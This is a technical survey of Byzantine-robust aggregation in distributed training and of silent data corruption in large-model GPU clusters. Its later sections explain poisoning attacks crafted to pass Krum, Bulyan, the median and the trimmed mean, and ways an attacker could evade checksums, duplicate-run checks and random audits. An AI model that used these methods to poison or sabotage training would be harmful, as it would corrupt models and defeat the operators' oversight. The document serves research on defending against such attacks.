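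Krum also wastes computation when no worker fails, because it discards the work of all workers but one. In the reviews NIPS published of *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), one reviewer observed that without failures the method "lags far behind simple averaging", and that in the experiments it showed its strength only once a third of the workers were Byzantine. The reviewer considered that an extremely high failure rate and voted against the paper, which NIPS accepted. The objection is fair if failures are only accidental, but an attacker who controls many accounts in an open system could reach a third. Another reviewer asked how anyone would know f.

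### From identical decisions to a good estimate

Lamport and colleagues required all loyal lieutenants to obey the same order. In training with a server, the server computes one update and sends the resulting model to all the workers, so they don't have to agree on anything. The aim is to keep that update close to the one the honest workers alone would have produced.

Blanchard and colleagues rejected the older approach of replication as unsuitable. If all workers first agree on a sample of data and then compute the same gradient, they repeat one another's work and lose the benefit of having many machines. If they agree only on the final update, they can't check whether anyone computed it from real data. There were also procedures for approximate agreement on vectors, but in one of them each worker's computation grows like nᵈ. That may be acceptable for robots meeting in a room, where d is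 2 or 3, but not for a model with billions of parameters.

In the usual setting, as Farhadkhani and colleagues describe it, the server is trusted and workers do not send messages to each other, so a worker cannot equivocate.

Without equivocation, an honest majority (f < n/2) is enough, whereas the Byzantine generals problem requires at least 3m + 1 generals to cope with m traitors. Tolerating ten misbehaving workers takes at least 21 workers in total, the same as the number of copies in Schneider's replicated service. Krum's 2017 condition raises the minimum to 23. If all honest workers sent the same gradient, the robust rules that Farhadkhani and colleagues study would return it, as a majority vote would.

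If half or more of the workers are Byzantine, no aggregation rule can work in general. Suppose three of six workers are Byzantine (f = 3), and three workers send 1 while the other three send 5. The honest workers could be the three that sent 1, with a true average of 1, or the three that sent 5, with a true average of 5. The server receives the same six numbers in both cases, so it has to give the same answer, and that answer is off by at least 2 in one of them.

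All of this relies on the server, which Blanchard and colleagues assume is reliable. They mention in a footnote that several copies could replace it. Those copies would have to agree on which gradients they received, and Castro and Liskov's algorithm requires 3f + 1 copies for that, where f is now the number of faulty servers.

If workers exchange gradients directly, without a server, equivocation becomes possible again. Suppose the two misbehaving workers in the example send −100 to some machines and +100 to others. A machine that receives −100 computes a median of 0.9, and one that receives +100 computes 1.05. Both are reasonable estimates, but the two machines now hold slightly different models, and the gap can widen every round. The workers therefore need a way to keep their models close, and if they require exact agreement with unsigned messages, the one-third limit applies again. For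 sparsely connected networks, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, mention a method in which the tolerable share of Byzantine workers depends on how well connected the network is.

Each honest machine gains one advantage over a server because it can trust its own gradient. In the standard setting, the server has no data of its own and so no gradient it can trust. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Fixing by Mixing* that some peer-to-peer methods compare incoming vectors with the machine's own gradient.

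### Honest workers with unusual data

The proof for Krum assumes that honest workers draw their data from the same distribution. In a datacentre, the operator can arrange this by shuffling the data before distributing it. In federated learning that isn't possible. A phone that is working correctly, but whose owner writes in a minority language, may send a gradient that looks like one from a broken or hostile machine.

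Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which every worker is honest. Suppose 11 workers send +1 and 10 send −1. The true average is about 0.05, but the median and Krum both give 1, ignoring nearly half of the data. With several parameters, taking the median of each entry can produce a vector that no worker sent. If three workers send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median of each entry is 0, and the model stops learning although all three gradients contain useful information.

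They also tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 20 workers, no attackers, and some digits made much rarer than others. When every worker drew from the same mix, the rules did about equally well. When the workers held different data, averaging still reached 98.8% accuracy, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median to 80.4%. The models trained with Krum and the median had in effect learned only the two or three most common digits. Larger samples reduce ordinary noise but wouldn't fix this problem, because the workers' data would still differ.

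Their remedy, bucketing, divides the vectors into random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. In the example with +1 and −1, random pairs often average to 0, which is close to the truth. But one misbehaving worker spoils its whole group. If the seven workers form three pairs and one group of one, two misbehaving workers can spoil two of the four groups, so the good groups are no longer a majority. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) still lists this lower tolerance and the extra computation among the drawbacks of such preparatory steps.

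Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces every vector with the average of the n − f vectors closest to it, including itself. In the seven-worker example, each honest value becomes 1.0, the average of the five honest values, and each −100 becomes −39.48. Krum or the median then returns exactly 1.0.

No method removes the problem entirely. Let G² be a bound on the average squared distance between the honest workers' gradients and their mean. Allouah and colleagues cite a proof that no algorithm can guarantee a final squared gradient smaller than a constant times (f/n) · G². A misbehaving minority can do more damage when the honest workers differ more, because the server can't determine how much of the variation comes from honest workers.

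### The robustness coefficient

Researchers now usually judge an aggregation rule by how far its output can stray from the honest average, relative to how much the honest vectors differ. By the definition of Allouah and colleagues, a rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any set S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over S),

where x̄ is the mean of the vectors in S. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better. S stands for the honest workers. Because the server doesn't know who they are, the inequality has to hold for every possible S. The definition makes no reference to attackers, defects or data.

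In the example, if S is the five honest workers, their mean is 1.0 and their average squared distance from it is 0.045. Krum's output of 0.9 has a squared error of 0.01, a ratio of 0.22. But the rule also has to cover the case where the two workers sending −100 are honest and have very unusual data, while those sending 1.05 and 1.35 misbehave. The mean of S is then −39.48, and the ratio rises to 0.67. Plain averaging with the original S has a ratio of about 18,500, which grows without limit as the broken workers send larger numbers, so averaging has no finite κ.

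No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), which is 2/3 for seven workers and f = 2. With 100 workers, this minimum is 0.125 for f = 10, 2 for f = 40 and 24.5 for f = 49, so robustness gets much worse well before half the workers are Byzantine.

Allouah and colleagues use the coefficient κ to bound the squared gradient of the honest workers' cost. After T rounds in which workers compute exact gradients on their own data, the bound is 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T, so longer training reduces only the second term. The trimmed mean's coefficient falls toward zero when few workers misbehave, but Krum's stays on the order of 1 because Krum outputs a single worker's vector even when all workers are honest. Mixing the vectors before applying Krum lowers its coefficient to the order of f/n.

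*Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter version that measures the spread among honest workers only in the direction where it is largest, instead of adding it up over all directions. The two versions are the same when the model has only one parameter. The paper applies the term "Byzantine failures" to everything from intermittent data corruption and hardware failure to sophisticated attacks, and calls workers "misbehaving" when the type of misbehavior doesn't matter.

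Engineers often prefer MultiKrum, which averages the m vectors with the lowest scores and so wastes less computation. Blanchard and colleagues sketched a proof in 2017 for a slower version that runs Krum repeatedly and removes the winner each time. They left open whether one could score the vectors once and take the best m. In *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues prove that this works whenever n is greater than 2f and m is at most n − f. They call it the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, but this is probably too strong, because earlier papers offered proofs under other definitions of resilience.

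They also define κ* as the smallest coefficient that a rule satisfies, which gives each rule a single value that doesn't depend on which bounds have been proved. For 100 workers and f = 10, their formulas put κ* between about 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum, and between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum with m = 90. MultiKrum's bounds are lower at these values, but the ranges overlap, so they don't prove that it is better.

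Their score counts one more neighbour than the 2017 rule, although they describe the two as the same. On the seven workers, this changes Krum's choice from 0.9 to 1.0. MultiKrum with m = 5 averages the five honest values and also returns 1.0. That result depends on the server's guess for f, the number of misbehaving workers. If the server assumes three and averages the best four values, it gets 0.91, which does little harm. If it assumes only one and averages the best six, it includes a −100 and gets −15.8.

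## Silent data corruption: wrong gradients from faulty hardware

The guarantees for Krum and its successors hold for any wrong gradient, whether it comes from an attacker or a faulty chip. Silent data corruption is the clearest current example of a hardware cause. It occurs regularly in large training runs, and because the hardware reports no error, the training program uses the wrong result as if it were correct.

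### How a chip miscalculates without an alarm

Datacentre memory usually has an error-correcting code, extra bits that let the hardware repair one flipped bit in a stored value and detect two. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on the training of two language models, points out that this code doesn't cover the GPU's arithmetic circuits. If a multiplier produces a wrong product, the memory stores it with a valid code.

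*LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes circuits stuck at 0 or 1 from signals that arrive too late for the next stage of a calculation. A late signal may cause an error only at certain voltages or temperatures, or with certain inputs, so the chip gives correct results most of the time. Chips also get worse with age. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a quarter of the cases of silent data corruption at ByteDance surfaced in tests before deployment, while 40% surfaced about a year after deployment. The vendor's analysis suggests that intensive computation gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits.

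The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. The 16-bit format bfloat16, common in training, writes a number as

±(1 + fraction) × 2^(E − 127),

with eight bits for the exponent E and seven for the fraction. For a gradient entry of 0.01, E is 120, or 01111000 in binary. Flipping the last exponent bit turns 0.01 into 0.02. Flipping the first turns it into about 3.4 × 10³⁶. A flip in the fraction changes the number by at most half.

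Whether an error occurs can depend on the data. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a processor that miscalculated powers only for particular values, and the errors did not appear in the logs. To isolate the defect, the engineers reduced a test program from 430,000 lines to 60. Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times on a faulty GPU. Where the correct value was −8.58 × 10²⁰, the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they rescaled the inputs, the errors appeared only in certain numerical ranges.

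### How often it happens

The rates of silent data corruption that researchers quote most come from Meta and Google. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training Llama 3, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's figure works out to one every nine days on about 16,000 GPUs. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) attributes 1.4% of the run's unexpected GPU interruptions to silent data corruption. The 5.5% that Salpekar and colleagues gave for another Meta job is higher partly because it includes other numerical problems.

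Counting interruptions probably misses most incidents of silent data corruption. Lei and colleagues monitored training at ByteDance for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, but only three of the incidents caused a visible training failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Meta's six interruptions come to one per 3.5 million GPU-hours. A single GPU is very reliable, with about one faulty device per 300 years of operation in the ByteDance data. The problem arises only because so many GPUs train the same model.

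### Fifteen faulty machines beside fifteen healthy ones

Ma and colleagues obtained 15 nodes (servers with several accelerator chips each) that had failed a cloud platform's tests because of silent data corruption. Some had been healthy at first and began to fail after use in training. The researchers paired each faulty node with a healthy one and trained the same model on both.

Healthy machines can produce slightly different results, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 + 4 gives 1000 when added from left to right, but 1010 when the two fours are added first. The researchers therefore used a compiler, XLA, that fixes the order of all instructions. All 15 healthy nodes then produced identical results, so any remaining difference had to come from a hardware fault.

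A second difficulty is that one wrong number spoils everything computed from it, even if the chip makes no further mistakes. Two kinds of synchronisation separate new errors from inherited ones:

- Computation synchronisation compares the two nodes after every submodule, meaning each attention or feed-forward block, and overwrites the faulty node's output with the healthy one's. The next block then starts from correct input.
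- Parameter synchronisation lets errors build up during one training step, compares the gradients, and then copies the healthy node's parameters to the faulty node.

In a third set of experiments they corrected nothing and let the errors accumulate over many steps.

With computation synchronisation, three of the 15 nodes produced no errors. On most of the others, only a tiny share of values was wrong, but some of these were off by enormous factors. In one computation on node 9, the wrong values differed from the correct ones by an average of nearly ten trillion times the correct value.

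The gradients nevertheless stayed close to correct. For each node, Ma and colleagues measured

max over steps of ‖g′ − g‖ / ‖g‖,

where g′ is the faulty node's gradient and g the healthy node's. The worst result was 5.1%, on node 11, which can turn the gradient's direction by at most three degrees. This is compatible with the enormous factors, since few values were wrong and a relative error can be huge when the right value is close to zero.

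Without any correction, the loss (another name for the cost) stayed nearly identical on faulty and healthy nodes during pre-training, but the parameters drifted apart. Node 13 matched its healthy partner exactly until step 450, then diverged quickly. Most faulty nodes drifted at similar rates, even though some made errors far more often than others. Ma and colleagues infer that a fault only nudges training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate.

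They also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on six question-answering tasks. Most faulty nodes produced models about as accurate as the healthy node's, and reshuffling the training data changed the answers at least as much as the faults did. But on a few nodes the loss spiked during training on one task, CosmosQA. Most of these runs recovered, but node 6 had a spike near the end of training, and the finished model got every question wrong.

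| Node | Wrong values in attention outputs | Largest gradient error | CosmosQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | none | none | 90.8% |
| 11 | 2.9% | 5.1% | 90.6% |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| 6 | 2 in a billion | 0.4% | 0% |

The columns come from separate experiments, but node 6 made very few errors in the first two and still had the worst outcome. Its models were fine on two other tasks. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, an IEEE Micro article, likewise finds, using real faulty hardware, that the damage depends strongly on how stable the training is.

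The experiment overstates the danger in one way, because a faulty node ran the whole model instead of sharing the work with healthy nodes. It may also understate how often errors occur, because synchronisation leaves the chips idle part of the time and less busy chips fail less. Node 14 rarely produced errors when the researchers synchronised every block, but its gradient was wrong at every step when they synchronised only once per step.

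### Errors that fade and errors that last

Faulty machines are scarce, and nobody can choose when they err, so other researchers inject errors into healthy GPUs. For *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) flipped bits during matrix multiplications while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect. Errors in the backward pass, which computes the gradient, did far more damage than errors in the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions. The effects of forward-pass errors mostly faded.

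When faults occurred about once every 100 steps, a 10,000-step run ended with the loss that a healthy run had reached 3,000 to 4,000 steps earlier. Each fault therefore set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. These were stress tests, with many more faults than real clusters have, placed where they did the most harm, so a typical fault probably sets training back less.

The damage lasts partly because of momentum, the running average of past gradients. With β = 0.9, a false gradient of 1,000 immediately adds 100 to the average and still contributes about 35 ten steps later. Training programs limit this by clipping, which multiplies any gradient longer than a threshold τ by τ divided by its length. Clipping contains most large errors, but if the length is infinite, the factor becomes zero and the whole gradient is lost. Altenbernd and colleagues warn that in distributed training one infinite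 value could discard a round's work by thousands of GPUs, though they didn't test this.

Tyagi and colleagues studied permanent defects in 7,664 complete training runs of two small language models. Each run used 16 GPUs, one of which had a simulated defect based on the chip's circuit design. Between 57% and 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) within 1% of the defect-free value, but some ended much higher. When training used the FP16 number format and the defect was active at every step, the median perplexity was 28.58, compared with 28.54 without a defect, but one run in 20 ended above 192.

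The number format also affects whether a fault crashes the run, which an operator would notice, or silently changes the result. For the smaller model, 16.7% of FP16 runs crashed and 11.0% finished with a changed perplexity. In the 8-bit format FP8, 41.9% crashed but only 0.5% finished with a changed perplexity.

Some runs with normal perplexity still scored lower on tests of language understanding. This seems to conflict with the harmless drift that Ma and colleagues mostly saw after fine-tuning. Tyagi and colleagues trained much smaller models from scratch, which may explain the difference.

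The size of a jump in the loss also does not reliably predict lasting harm. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, injected errors into different parts of a model and compared the largest change in loss with the final change. Errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that set how much weight each earlier word receives, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest final difference. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused a larger jump that then faded.

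### Detecting the error and finding the GPU

Altenbernd and colleagues recompute the latest step whenever the size of the parameter update jumps. This returned the final loss to its fault-free value at all three model sizes and added about 1% to the running time. However, they switched the fault off during the recomputation, and a real fault might recur.

Xia and colleagues tested the same detector against their own injected errors. It slowed training by 11% to 12% and removed only about 40% of the increase in perplexity caused by small errors. Their own system always computes the queries and keys twice, monitors the rest of the forward pass for unusual magnitudes, and rescales gradients so that harmful bit flips tend to shrink a value instead of enlarging it. This system kept training close to normal, with an overhead of 1.65% on one model and 6.76% on another. Each team's method did best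 in its own tests, so neither result establishes how well recomputation works on real faults.

Checksums avoid recomputing everything. To check a matrix product AB, one adds up the entries in each row and compares the totals with A multiplied by the row sums of B. For

A = (1 2; 3 4), B = (5 6; 7 8), AB = (19 22; 43 50),

the row sums of AB are 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by them also gives 41 and 93. If a faulty circuit returns 54 instead of 50, the second total becomes 97 and exposes the error.

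Ma and colleagues couldn't detect real faults reliably this way. Lei and colleagues found that rounding in bfloat16 hides many errors, so their system, AEGIS, adds up the totals at higher precision before the GPU rounds the result. Training programs already compute some intermediate results twice to save memory, and AEGIS compares the two. It reruns a suspicious multiplication when the GPU would otherwise be idle. Of eight machines with known faults, AEGIS caught all eight, whereas the vendor's diagnostic tests caught two. In production it slowed training by 0.86%. Other checks later found another faulty GPU, which had made errors in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't cover.

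Even when corruption causes a visible symptom, such as a loss spike, engineers usually suspect their software first and can spend weeks looking for a bug that doesn't exist. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs from the same saved state, six of which had loss spikes, at different steps. Their system, SDCHunter, gives two copies of the model the same data and compares the results bit by bit at several points. Once it finds a mismatch, training can resume without the affected machines while engineers replay the step to find the defective GPU. Failure rates for defective GPUs ranged from every replay to one in 100 million, so a short test can easily miss one. SDCHunter has dealt with 40 incidents.

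Removing a faulty GPU has a lasting benefit because the faults recur on the same devices. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second, as engineers took faulty GPUs out of service. One GPU passed every test after a reboot and failed again a month later. In the Laguna training, a defective machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, because the numbers passing through the model were smaller then.

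### What changes if the worker is hostile

A worker with a defective GPU is Byzantine in the broad sense, since it can send almost any gradient. It fits the narrow sense less well because it probably sends every receiver the same wrong gradient, given that Lei and colleagues found no corruption in the communication between GPUs, which has its own error checks.

A faulty GPU also doesn't read other workers' gradients, change its behaviour in response to a tighter threshold, or coordinate with a second faulty GPU, as an attacker might. Because the defect depends on the data, the GPU may pass a test whose numbers don't trigger it and then fail in training. This can look like evasion, but engineers can replay the numbers that triggered the defect, and the GPU won't behave differently because it is being tested.

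Recomputing on the same worker relies on this most heavily. Xia and colleagues assume that a fault won't affect two executions identically, but an adversary who controls the worker can return the same false gradient twice. A permanently stuck circuit could also produce the same wrong gradient twice, which is a reason to run the second computation on a different GPU.

Checksums also fail if the adversary knows the formula. In the example above, an adversary can change the second row from 43 and 50 to 47 and 46, which keeps the total at 93. A random fault would rarely produce two errors that cancel exactly. The multiplication signature from 1982 has the same weakness.

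Comparing duplicate runs can also work against an adversary, but it requires stricter conditions than it does for faulty chips. The second run and the comparison must both take place on machines the adversary doesn't control. If the operator trusts neither machine used for the runs, a mismatch proves that one result is wrong but not which one. The worker must also send its gradient before it learns whether the operator will check that step, because otherwise it could behave correctly only when a check is due. SDCHunter starts after an anomaly such as a loss spike, so an attack that causes no anomaly would never trigger it.

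Random checks work better against frequent errors than against rare, well-chosen ones. If the operator duplicates a random 1% of steps, a worker that sends wrong gradients in 500 steps has a 0.7% chance of escaping every check. A worker that sends only one wrong gradient has a 99% chance. An adversary, unlike a faulty GPU, can choose the step where he expects to do the most harm. Checking every step removes this weakness but requires doing all the work twice, which is why Blanchard and colleagues rejected replication.

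Removing a node still works against an attacker if the operator has identified the right node and the attacker can't return through another. If the attacker got in through software that every machine runs, replacing one GPU won't keep them out. The attacker could also compute correctly during every replay, and the engineers would then probably return the node to service or blame a software bug.

### What robust aggregation would add in a datacentre

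A median or trimmed mean would limit the damage in the round where the error occurs, before anyone has detected it. It doesn't require deterministic software, and it would also protect against an intruder who had taken over a few machines.

Robust aggregation would add very little for small errors. A gradient that is wrong by 5.1% looks like an honest one, because the gradients from the five honest workers in the Krum example scattered by about 21%. If 99 healthy workers send gradients of similar size, plain averaging already reduces such an error to about 0.05%. Robust aggregation also can't repair a fault that occurs after the gradients have been combined, while a machine updates or stores the parameters.

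Robust rules have drawbacks in every round, including the great majority in which nothing is wrong. They discard some correct information, which can reduce accuracy, and they complicate communication. Machines can add gradients together as they pass them along, but to take a median, some machine has to receive every worker's separate value for a parameter. In Meta's system, each unit that contributes a gradient is a group of several thousand GPUs, so rejecting a contribution because of one bad chip would waste the work of thousands of good ones and leave the faulty GPU in the cluster.

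An operator who owns every machine can inspect, rerun and replace them, so detecting and removing faulty ones is usually the better choice if the overhead is around 1%. A robust statistic can still help as an alarm. Xia and colleagues compare the size of signals in each worker's forward pass with the median for the other workers, and recompute the step if a worker stands out. On one model, this caught 41 of 48 large injected errors but only 17 of 48 small ones. Across both models, it raised one false alarm in 1,628 steps.

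## Attacks designed to pass a robust aggregation rule

A faulty GPU sends whatever its defect produces. An attacker can study the aggregation rule first and choose a wrong gradient that the server will accept. In the seven-worker example, five honest workers sent 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.35, and two broken ones sent −100. Suppose an attacker controls those two and has both send 0.6, just below the lowest honest value. Krum adds up each vector's squared distances to its three nearest neighbours and picks the lowest score:

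| Vector sent | Its three nearest neighbours | Score | Score when the two sent −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.9 | 0.0600 | 0.2525 |
| 0.9 | 1.0, 1.05, 0.7 | 0.0725 | 0.0725 |
| 1.0 | 1.05, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.1025 | 0.1025 |
| 1.05 | 1.0, 0.9, 1.35 | 0.1150 | 0.1150 |
| 1.35 | 1.05, 1.0, 0.9 | 0.4150 | 0.4150 |
| 0.6 (both) | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.1000 | 20,321.30 |

Krum now selects 0.7, the lowest honest value, instead of 0.9, because the attacker's two vectors are close enough to 0.7 to give it the best score. Since the honest average is 1.0, Krum's error rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The median stays at 0.9 and the trimmed mean at 0.87. The plain average, which the two values of −100 had lowered to −27.9, is now about 0.89, so it does better than Krum.

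A gradient of 0.7 still points in the right direction, so the attack only shortens the step. It does more harm near a minimum, where honest gradients are small compared with their scatter. If every number in the example is 0.9 lower, the honest average is 0.1. Krum's choice depends only on the differences between vectors, so it picks the same worker and returns −0.2, which moves the parameter the wrong way.

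### More parameters, more room

Real models have many parameters, which helps the attacker. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, pointed out that you can't tell from the distance between two gradients whether they differ slightly in every entry or by a lot in one.

If the honest gradients of a model with a million parameters have a standard deviation of 0.01 in each entry, each lies about 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10 from their mean, and any two lie about 14 apart. An attacker who sends the honest mean with 10 added to a single entry is also about 14 from each honest gradient. Distance alone therefore doesn't distinguish this vector from an honest one, although one entry is off by 1,000 standard deviations. The error an attacker can hide this way grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. Several attackers who send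 the same vector can hide a larger error from Krum, because it counts their vectors as one another's neighbours.

In the main experiments, the attacker controlled nearly half of the workers. On MNIST, with 27 attackers among 57 workers, the attack lasted only the first 50 of 1,000 rounds, but the model trained with Krum never recovered. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, 18 attackers among 39 workers reduced Krum's accuracy by 33%. These results don't contradict the proof for Krum, which guarantees only that training reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat, and a model in such a region can be useless.

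El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan as a remedy. It applies a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select n − 2f gradients. For each parameter, it then averages the n − 4f selected values closest to their median, which excludes a single inflated entry. With nine attackers among 39 workers, Bulyan matched the accuracy of averaging only the honest gradients. It requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so tolerating two attackers takes eleven workers, compared with seven for Krum.

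### Small shifts in the same direction

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) soon showed that an attacker can defeat Bulyan if its workers make small, coordinated changes to many parameters. Earlier defences had assumed that an attacker has to change at least some parameters by a large amount.

Suppose an attacker controls 24 of 50 workers. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers whose values lie further out than his own. In a normal distribution, about 4% of values, or two in 50, lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If all 24 workers send the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations for every parameter, their value will probably be the median. The attacker can estimate the mean and standard deviation from the data on his own machines, so he doesn't have to see anyone else's.

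In a CIFAR-10 experiment by Baruch and colleagues, an attacker controlling 20% of the workers shifted every parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 66% with Krum, 52% with Bulyan, 45% with a trimmed mean and 28% with the plain average. These must be relative losses, because the model reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Bulyan did worse than the trimmed mean because its first stage discards honest gradients. In a similar test on MNIST, this could raise the attacker's share from 24% of the workers to 48% of the gradients entering the second stage.

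The plain average did best because it dilutes the shift. If 20% of the workers shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of that. But an operator can't rely on averaging, since the attacker could have one worker send an enormous gradient while the others send small shifts.

*Fall of Empires* (2019) also derives attacks from the theory of the defences. These attacks manipulate the inner product (the scalar product in Krum's guarantee). The paper also proposes a revised definition of Byzantine tolerance.

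### The attack as an optimisation problem

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, turned the search for a harmful update into a calculation that the attacker repeats in every round. In their set-up, workers send models instead of gradients, which makes no difference for the rules they study. Let w be the model that the server would produce without an attack and w′ the model it produces with one. Let s be a list with +1 for every parameter that would have increased in that round and −1 for every parameter that would have decreased. The attacker chooses his updates to maximise

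sᵀ(w − w′),

which measures how far the attack pushes the parameters back against the direction they would have taken.

To attack Krum, the attacker takes the current model and moves every parameter a distance λ in the wrong direction. One malicious worker sends this model, and the others send nearly identical ones so that it has close neighbours. The attacker starts with λ at an upper bound and halves it until Krum selects the first worker's model.

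An attacker who knows the honest values can do the most damage to the trimmed mean by sending any numbers beyond the honest extreme on the wrong side. The trimmed mean therefore gave 0.87 for both −100 and 0.6. The two broken workers that sent −100 had already done the most damage possible, and an attacker would choose 0.6 only because it is less conspicuous. But two workers with real defects would be unlikely to err in the same direction for every parameter. If one sends −100 and the other +100, the trimmed mean is 0.98.

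The table gives error rates for a simple classifier on MNIST with 100 workers, 20 of them controlled by the attacker. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the data and models on the workers he controls, while one with full knowledge sees those on all 100.

| Rule | No attack | Random noise | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
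| Median | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, the attack with partial knowledge raised Krum's error from 0.16 to 0.90, which is no better than random guessing.

### What an attacker has and a faulty chip lacks

El Mhamdi and colleagues call their adversary omniscient but not omnipotent. It sees every gradient and all the code, but it can't impersonate other workers. It also can't delay messages, as Castro and Liskov's adversary can. Omniscience combines several advantages, and a real attacker may have some of them without the others.

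An attacker who knows the honest updates can judge how extreme he can make his own. In the seven-worker example, sending 0.58 makes Krum choose 0.7, but sending 0.57 goes too far and Krum goes back to choosing 0.9. Full knowledge more than doubled the error for the trimmed mean but made little difference for Krum. The proof for Krum requires honest workers to draw from the same distribution, which also lets the attacker estimate their updates from his own data.

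The attacker may also know the aggregation rule, which an operator might publish for transparency. Fang and colleagues tested attacks designed for a different rule from the one in use. An attack designed for Krum raised the trimmed mean's error only from 0.12 to 0.15, and one designed for the trimmed mean left Krum's error at 0.14. But Baruch and colleagues used one set of values against all the defences, so keeping the rule secret offers limited protection.

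Collusion matters most against Krum. If one of the two misbehaving workers in the example sends 0.6 and the other sends −100, then 0.7 has one fewer close neighbour and Krum selects 0.9 again. Two faulty chips with the same defect might send similar values, but those values would be close to a particular honest worker's only by chance.

An attacker can also adapt from round to round. The attack of Fang and colleagues recomputes the wrong direction each round, so small deviations accumulate. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* had already identified the resulting dependence between rounds as a main difficulty for proofs, and allowed the set of faulty machines to change each round. A server that reverts to an earlier model when the training error jumps won't stop the attack of Fang and colleagues, because the training error keeps falling.

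### What guarantees and tests cover

A worst-case guarantee covers both a stuck circuit and an attacker, because it has to hold for every vector a worker could send. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) goes further and states that untargeted attacks and Byzantine failures do not differ from the perspective of detection. This is true in that a fault could produce any message an attacker sends. In practice, however, a value of −100 is much easier to detect than 0.6, and accidents rarely produce the most harmful inconspicuous values.

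A test with random faults covers far less than one with updates crafted to defeat the rule. In the MNIST results of Fang and colleagues, random noise barely changed the error of any of the three rules, while crafted updates raised the error of each. Noise did some harm on other datasets. On CH-MNIST, a set of tissue images, it raised the trimmed mean's error from 0.17 to 0.25, while crafted updates raised it to 0.69. The noise had the same spread as the honest models, so these tests show little about how the rules handle the enormous values that a flipped exponent bit can cause. A test with a known attack is also limited, because it covers only that attack.

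The guarantees have a different weakness, which is that they can hold while the model gets much worse. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) promises the best accuracy that is statistically possible when some machines are Byzantine, and describes the remaining loss as unavoidable. For k examples per worker, Fang and colleagues give the error bound, up to constant and logarithmic factors, as

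f / (n√k) + 1 / √(nk).

With 100 workers, 20 of them misbehaving, and 600 examples per worker, the first term is about 0.008 and the second 0.004. But the formula omits a constant that could be 1 or 100, and in practice its size can determine whether the model is usable. Fang and colleagues stress that such bounds still hold during their attack.

### Defences since

Fang and colleagues also tested a defence against their own attacks. The server keeps 100 labelled examples, checks how each worker's model affects the combined model's performance on them, and drops the f most harmful models. When the server measured harm by the loss, the defence reduced the trimmed mean's error under the attack designed for that rule from 0.23 to 0.12, the same as without an attack. For Krum, the best version of the defence reduced the error only from 0.72 to 0.48. The defence can also backfire, because the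 server sometimes removes honest models.

Nearest neighbour mixing, which averages each vector with those closest to it, helps much less against crafted updates than against crude faults. It let Krum recover the honest average of 1.0 when two workers sent −100. When they send 0.6, mixing improves Krum's output only from 0.7 to 0.76, and it makes the median worse, lowering it from 0.9 to 0.85.

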